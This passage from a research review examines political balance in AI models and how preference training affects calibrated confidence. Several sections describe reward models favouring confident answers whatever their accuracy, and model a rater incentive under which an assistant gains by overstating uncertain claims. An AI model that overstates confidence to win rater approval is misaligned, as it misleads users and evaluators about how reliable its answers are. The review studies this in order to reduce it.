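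Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, left the biased feedback in place. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label naming the article's slant. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which the model had never seen in training. They hoped the model would learn how labels relate to slant and work out what an unbiased article looks like.

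On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the model trained with labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for one trained on the same articles without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the extra words in the prompt did not cause it. The original model, given the same request to be unbiased but none of this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles. Related Claude models wrote the articles and graded the results, and Harris and colleagues call the findings directional.

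The method could help with lopsided panels. A developer who knew each rater's position on an issue could label her votes with it, then ask the trained assistant for answers that suit an impartial rater. Harris and colleagues used generated articles and no real votes, so this remains a guess.

### What assistants write about Swedish politics

Questionnaires often find that models lean left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places most larger models in the left-libertarian part of the political map, but the language of the questions and the wording of the instructions shift the results. Tam attributes part of the lean to the format. A model that must agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot give both sides, so its answer may reveal a lean that users would rarely see in ordinary conversation.

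Bruinsma and colleagues gave six models ordinary writing tasks before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from popular online voting guides, added 10 of their own, and combined these with 77 tasks such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every answer by how far it supported or opposed the proposal.

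The table counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's answers to the neutral prompts were of one kind.

| Model | Neutral or mixed | Only arguments in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 of 107 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal, which probably reflects the prompts more than the models' politics. In the researchers' example, the neutral version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a case in favour. If so, the table shows how often a model adds the other side when the task leans one way. OpenAI's model usually did, and Grok rarely did. The wide range suggests that balance depends heavily on developers' choices, since all six companies presumably have access to similar methods.

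When a prompt openly asked for one side, the models complied with 97% to 99% of requests for a negative case and 83% to 93% of requests for a positive one. So their balance was a default that users could easily override, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards intend.

On average, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The models differed more clearly on single issues. Grok's answers supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the other five models averaged about zero. Its answers also opposed a third legal gender, which the other models' answers mostly supported. An average over 97 issues can hide such leanings, because support for one party's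 migration policy can cancel out support for another's welfare policy.

The classification needs checking. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 answers for two people to code independently, but the coding is unfinished. Each model also answered each prompt only once.

### Partisan structure beneath balanced output

Training that makes answers balanced may leave a model's underlying associations unchanged. Tam looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model, which only continues text, with the version Meta trained to be an assistant. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base model continued "be a disaster for the American people", but on abortion it took the progressive side. The assistant version described Medicare for All neutrally, called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against.

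To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in its activations that separates Republican from Democratic text, then measured where 84 prompts fell along it. The prompts spread over a range of 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the assistant. Five internal features linked to partisan messages, such as attacks on President Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the assistant.

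She also added one of these partisan features to both models' activations. This shifted the models equally along the partisan direction, but only the base model wrote partisan text. Given the prompt "DEI programs in the federal government are", the base model called them "a joke", while the assistant still described their purpose. Tam concludes that training disconnected partisan knowledge from the assistant's output without removing it. In earlier work, pushing the assistant along the whole partisan direction, not just one feature, had produced partisan text.

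The interventions are stronger evidence than the narrower range. Tam found the partisan direction using the assistant's activations, so it may fit the base model poorly, and she warns against treating the base model's scores as a measure of its politics. She also studied one small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

The finding also bears on what raters reward. Meta trained this assistant partly on preference comparisons, without reinforcement learning, and it lost the base model's partisan voice almost entirely. If those comparisons had strongly favored taking a side, the assistant would probably have kept that voice. But Meta also trained it on example answers, and Tam's comparison can't separate the two effects.

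Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, found another political unevenness that persists after assistant training. Across ten models and 37 languages, models were worse at predicting texts by far-right and nationalist parties than texts by social-democratic parties, as measured by perplexity. The scores of base models and their assistant versions were highly correlated, which suggests that the unevenness comes from the original training text rather than from raters. Higher perplexity on a party's texts doesn't mean that a model opposes the party, but perplexity was correlated with how well models translated political texts, so a model could serve some parties' supporters worse without ever stating an opinion.

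Tam's main worry is that, as an assistant picks up clues to a user's politics during a conversation, its activations may move along the partisan direction until its answers change, as they did under her interventions. Her experiments used single prompts, so they didn't test this. Jain and colleagues provide some support for the worry. They found that models tailored political explanations to students whose politics the models had inferred correctly.

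## What the pressure does to calibrated uncertainty

An assistant can treat opposing views alike and still be badly calibrated, for instance by stating guesses as facts. If raters prefer plain statements to hedged ones, training on their choices could worsen calibration even on nonpolitical questions.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an assistant attaches a confidence q, between 0 and 1, to each claim it makes. It is calibrated if, for every value of q,

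P(claim is true, given stated confidence q) = q

To measure calibration, researchers sort claims into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that are true. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin, is the expected calibration error. An assistant that claims certainty every time and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.40.

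The Brier score, which dates from 1950, grades claims one at a time:

Brier score = average of (q − o)²

Here o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If seven of ten claims are true, an assistant that states 100% confidence in each scores 0.30, one that states 50% scores 0.25, and one that states 70% scores 0.21.

If a claim has a chance p of being true and the assistant states a probability q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, so the assistant does best by stating exactly p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score also improves with knowledge. An assistant that could pick out the seven true claims, and stated 100% for those and 0% for the others, would score a perfect 0. The assistant that says 70% every time is equally well calibrated but much less informative.

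A value judgement has no outcome o to put into the formula. There is no agreed answer key for moral claims, even if they are true or false, as some philosophers hold. A person can be 70% sure that the death penalty is wrong, but no one can check whether 70% of the moral judgements she holds with that confidence are correct. Calibration still applies to the factual claims in an answer about values, including claims about public opinion such as "most residents support the change".

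### When balance misleads

Suppose a user asks whether sending social workers to mental-health calls would reduce arrests, and the evidence favours "yes" by odds of nine to one. (The odds and the answers below are invented.) An assistant could answer in three ways:

- Flat: "Yes, it would reduce arrests."
- Balanced: one paragraph on the research that finds fewer arrests, and an equally long one on the research that finds no effect.
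- Calibrated: "Very probably, at about nine chances in ten. Most cities that tried it had fewer arrests than similar cities that didn't. The main reason for doubt is that these cities volunteered, and may have been changing their policing anyway. Whether fewer arrests would justify the cost depends on what else you want from the budget."

The two equal paragraphs make the question look like a toss-up, which is false balance. The flat answer leaves out the one-in-ten chance that it is wrong. If readers come away 50% sure from the first and 100% sure from the second, their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.10, compared with 0.09 for readers of the calibrated answer.

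By the Brier score, false balance misleads far more than flat assertion. But the Brier score caps the penalty for being certain and wrong, while the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, makes it infinite. Which answer does more harm depends on the decision. A neglected 10% chance matters far more to someone choosing a drug than to someone settling an argument.

The calibrated answer takes a position on the facts and leaves the value question to the user. Balance conflicts with calibration only when an assistant applies it to the facts.

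Developers can reply that their standards already rule out false balance. Anthropic's standards require factual accuracy and ask for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This reply works for settled facts but is weaker when researchers are split nine to one, because a serious minority may still dissent. There is then no consensus, and a rule that calls for several perspectives doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Wikipedia's policy of showing how much support each view has gives better guidance. Tests of even-handedness can also encourage false balance, because a grader that looks for equally strong evidence in answers for opposing sides may mark down a model that honestly reports weak evidence for one of them.

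### When overstating pays

A simple model shows when raters' choices reward overstatement. A rater sees a plain claim and a hedged version of it. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, h the bonus she gives the plain version for its manner, v the chance that she notices an error, and c the penalty she applies if she does. Assume that a hedged mistake escapes the penalty. The plain version gains h for certain and loses c with probability v(1 − p), so it comes out ahead on average when

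h > v(1 − p)c

With p = 0.7, v = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.06. The assistant therefore gains by dropping the hedge from a claim with a 30% chance of being false if the rater's preference for plain statements is worth more than 6% of the penalty for a noticed error. The threshold is even lower if the rater also penalizes hedged mistakes.

Rearranging the formula gives 1 − h/(vc) as the level of confidence above which plain assertion is the better strategy. The table holds h at 0.06 and c at 1.

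| Chance that the rater notices an error | Plain assertion pays when the claim's chance of being true exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (it always pays) |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 100% | 94% |

A value of 0.2 for v is plausible. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found errors in about a fifth as many ordinary answers as the researchers did. For answers written in an assertive style, they found errors in less than a tenth as many. These ratios are crude estimates of v because the two groups may have flagged different answers. If an assertive style lowers v to 0.09, the threshold for a claim with p = 0.7 falls from 0.06 to below 0.03.

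Overstating is rewarded less when raters can check answers. If they catch every error, the threshold at p = 0.7 rises to 0.30, and a mild preference for plain statements is no longer enough to reward overstating. Developers can help raters catch more errors by giving them more time, a search engine or expert training. None of these helps much when the evidence is unsettled, because there is no answer to look up. On contested empirical questions v is therefore close to zero, and almost any preference for plain statements rewards overstating.

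Checking also has to penalize confident mistakes more than admissions of doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing, however unsure it is. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually has the same flaw, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of stated confidence. Some of the pressure to overstate would therefore remain even if developers stopped using raters.

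### Preference training and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained on human preferences gave mostly high ratings, while the same models had used more of the scale before that training. The researchers then attached random confidence ratings to answers from a benchmark for reward models. The reward models consistently preferred an answer with a high rating to the same answer with a low one, whether or not the answer was good.

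They tried two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on poor ones. In the second, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without its confidence rating, "average" is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point better than average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. The signs reverse for an answer one point worse than average.

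The table gives calibration error averaged over six sets of questions that the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The averages are calculated from the published figures. MT-Bench is a benchmark of conversational quality, scored out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: error | Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench | Mistral 7B: error | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.43 | 7.34 | 0.40 | 7.65 |
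| Standard | 0.41 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 7.84 |
| Standard, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 7.81 | 0.41 | 7.83 |
| Corrected reward model | 0.37 | 8.05 | 0.33 | 7.95 |
| Adjusted score | 0.33 | 7.87 | 0.35 | 7.92 |

These averages barely changed, although Leng and colleagues write that standard training worsened calibration. Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six sets, and its accuracy rose on all four. Both models were already badly overconfident before preference training, so it can't have caused most of their overconfidence.

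The third row is better evidence of harm. Standard training prompts included no request for a confidence rating, so the reward model, which is biased towards high ratings, had none to score. When the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, the error rose in both models.

The remedies cut the error by up to a fifth compared with standard training, with little change in MT-Bench scores. On the common-sense questions, the adjusted score reduced Llama's error from 0.17 to 0.05. But on school mathematics without written working, where Llama answered about one question in ten correctly but nearly always expressed certainty, the error fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. MT-Bench doesn't include confidence ratings or human raters, so it doesn't measure whether people would find the less confident answers less helpful.

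Both remedies seem suitable for contested questions because they don't require a known right answer. They rely on the reward model's score for an answer instead of whether the answer is true, so an assistant trained this way could learn to sound sure about a disputed question when raters are likely to approve.

Fein and colleagues, who correct for hedging by removing a direction from a reward model's activations, applied a similar correction to statements of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. They measured how closely the confidence level that a reward model scored highest tracked whether it had ranked the correct answer first. In one model, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In the model that led the benchmark, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. Some of a reward model's preference for confidence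 evidently reflects real knowledge, which too strong a correction removes.

### Rewarding honest confidence

When the right answer is known, a developer can pay for calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The first term pays for accuracy and the second subtracts the Brier score. A model that is right with 100% confidence earns 1, and one that is wrong with 100% confidence earns −1. Admitting to 0% confidence in a wrong answer earns 0.

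A model can't exploit this by giving answers that it knows are wrong and labelling them 0%, because a calibrated answer with chance p of being right scores p² on average, so a better answer always scores higher on average. This isn't true of the logarithmic score, under which a calibrated answer with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake labelled 0%.

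Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the remaining text often left the answer uncertain.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
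| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding calibration as well as correctness lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one point. On other tasks, rewarding correctness alone made the model's calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved its original calibration error. This improvement is much larger than the one from correcting preference rewards, but it comes from a small model, and the experiment had no human raters.

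Later methods use the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds the Brier score into fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the fact that users differ in how much risk of error they accept. Averaging its reward evenly over all levels of risk gives 2qo − q², which equals Damani and colleagues' formula because o is always 0 or 1.

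All these methods need a known answer, so a developer can apply them to trivia and mathematics and hope the habit carries over to disputed questions. The improvement on other tasks is encouraging, but those tasks also had settled answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric unconnected to the model's internal uncertainty.

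There is little evidence on whether people like answers from models trained to express uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), three graduate students compared a new method's answers with those of an earlier one on 120 examples. Both methods teach models to express uncertainty, so the comparison can't show how much a developer's ratings would fall if hedged answers replaced plain ones.

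### How users respond to hedges

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. It raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its correctness, and by 2 points when the confidence was misplaced.

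Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. Calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, while high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Confidence therefore affected the ratings about five times as much as calibration did, although calibration made the advice much more valuable. Some of that gap is fair, because advice given with serious doubts is less useful. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would mostly reward confidence.

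People don't always favour the more direct style. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants ranked "Alternative Framing" above every other style of AI help for evaluating information. The "Oracle" style significantly helped them choose correctly, but they didn't prefer it to more contemplative styles.

People learn to use hedges well when they get feedback on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which participants learned after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on an AI agent. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the agent gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants were right 76% of the time during those questions and only 86% afterwards, even though the agent's hedging was accurate from then on. When the agent instead hedged five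 correct answers, participants' accuracy recovered from 66% to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence can make later hedges less useful.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found a fuller recovery. Its 200 participants judged whether an AI was right using only the confidence percentage it stated, and got feedback each time. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose percentages weren't inflated. The overconfident AI exaggerated consistently, so participants could learn to discount its percentages. The agent in the trivia game used the same emphatic phrases for right and wrong answers, so discounting them couldn't help participants tell which answers were right.

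These experiments measured decisions, but a user can use a hedge well without rating the answer higher. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings with 5,151 participants, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers included an indication of confidence or sources, and others had neither. The indicators had a small effect on trust and perceived accuracy, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

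So feedback doesn't seem to make people reward hedging, but it may stop them from rewarding confidence. In the threshold, feedback raises v and moves h towards zero, and both changes reduce the gain from overstating. The missing experiment would give people repeated feedback and then have them choose between plain and hedged answers to new questions.

Without feedback, people may not notice that an assistant is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. With feedback after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded people 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. The experiment varied accuracy,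 not hedging, but people who can't detect consistent error are unlikely to detect poor calibration. Someone who asks about police budgets usually gets no feedback either, because nothing that happens soon afterwards will show whether the answer was right.

Hedges can also do harm. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), acceptance of correct answers fell from 87% to 49% when the system hedged them by mistake, though the samples were small. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that one type of fine-grained uncertainty cue made people less likely to check answers elsewhere, apparently because they relied on the cue instead. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people made better decisions when an AI exaggerated its confidence. Exaggeration can help when people give advice too little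 weight, but it would make matters worse for anyone who already trusts the assistant too much.

Developers could get some of the missing feedback from once-open questions that have since been settled, such as whether a drug trial would succeed or a new law would reduce road deaths. Forecasters have long used the Brier score on questions like these. The outcomes would have to postdate the model's training data, or the test would measure its memory.
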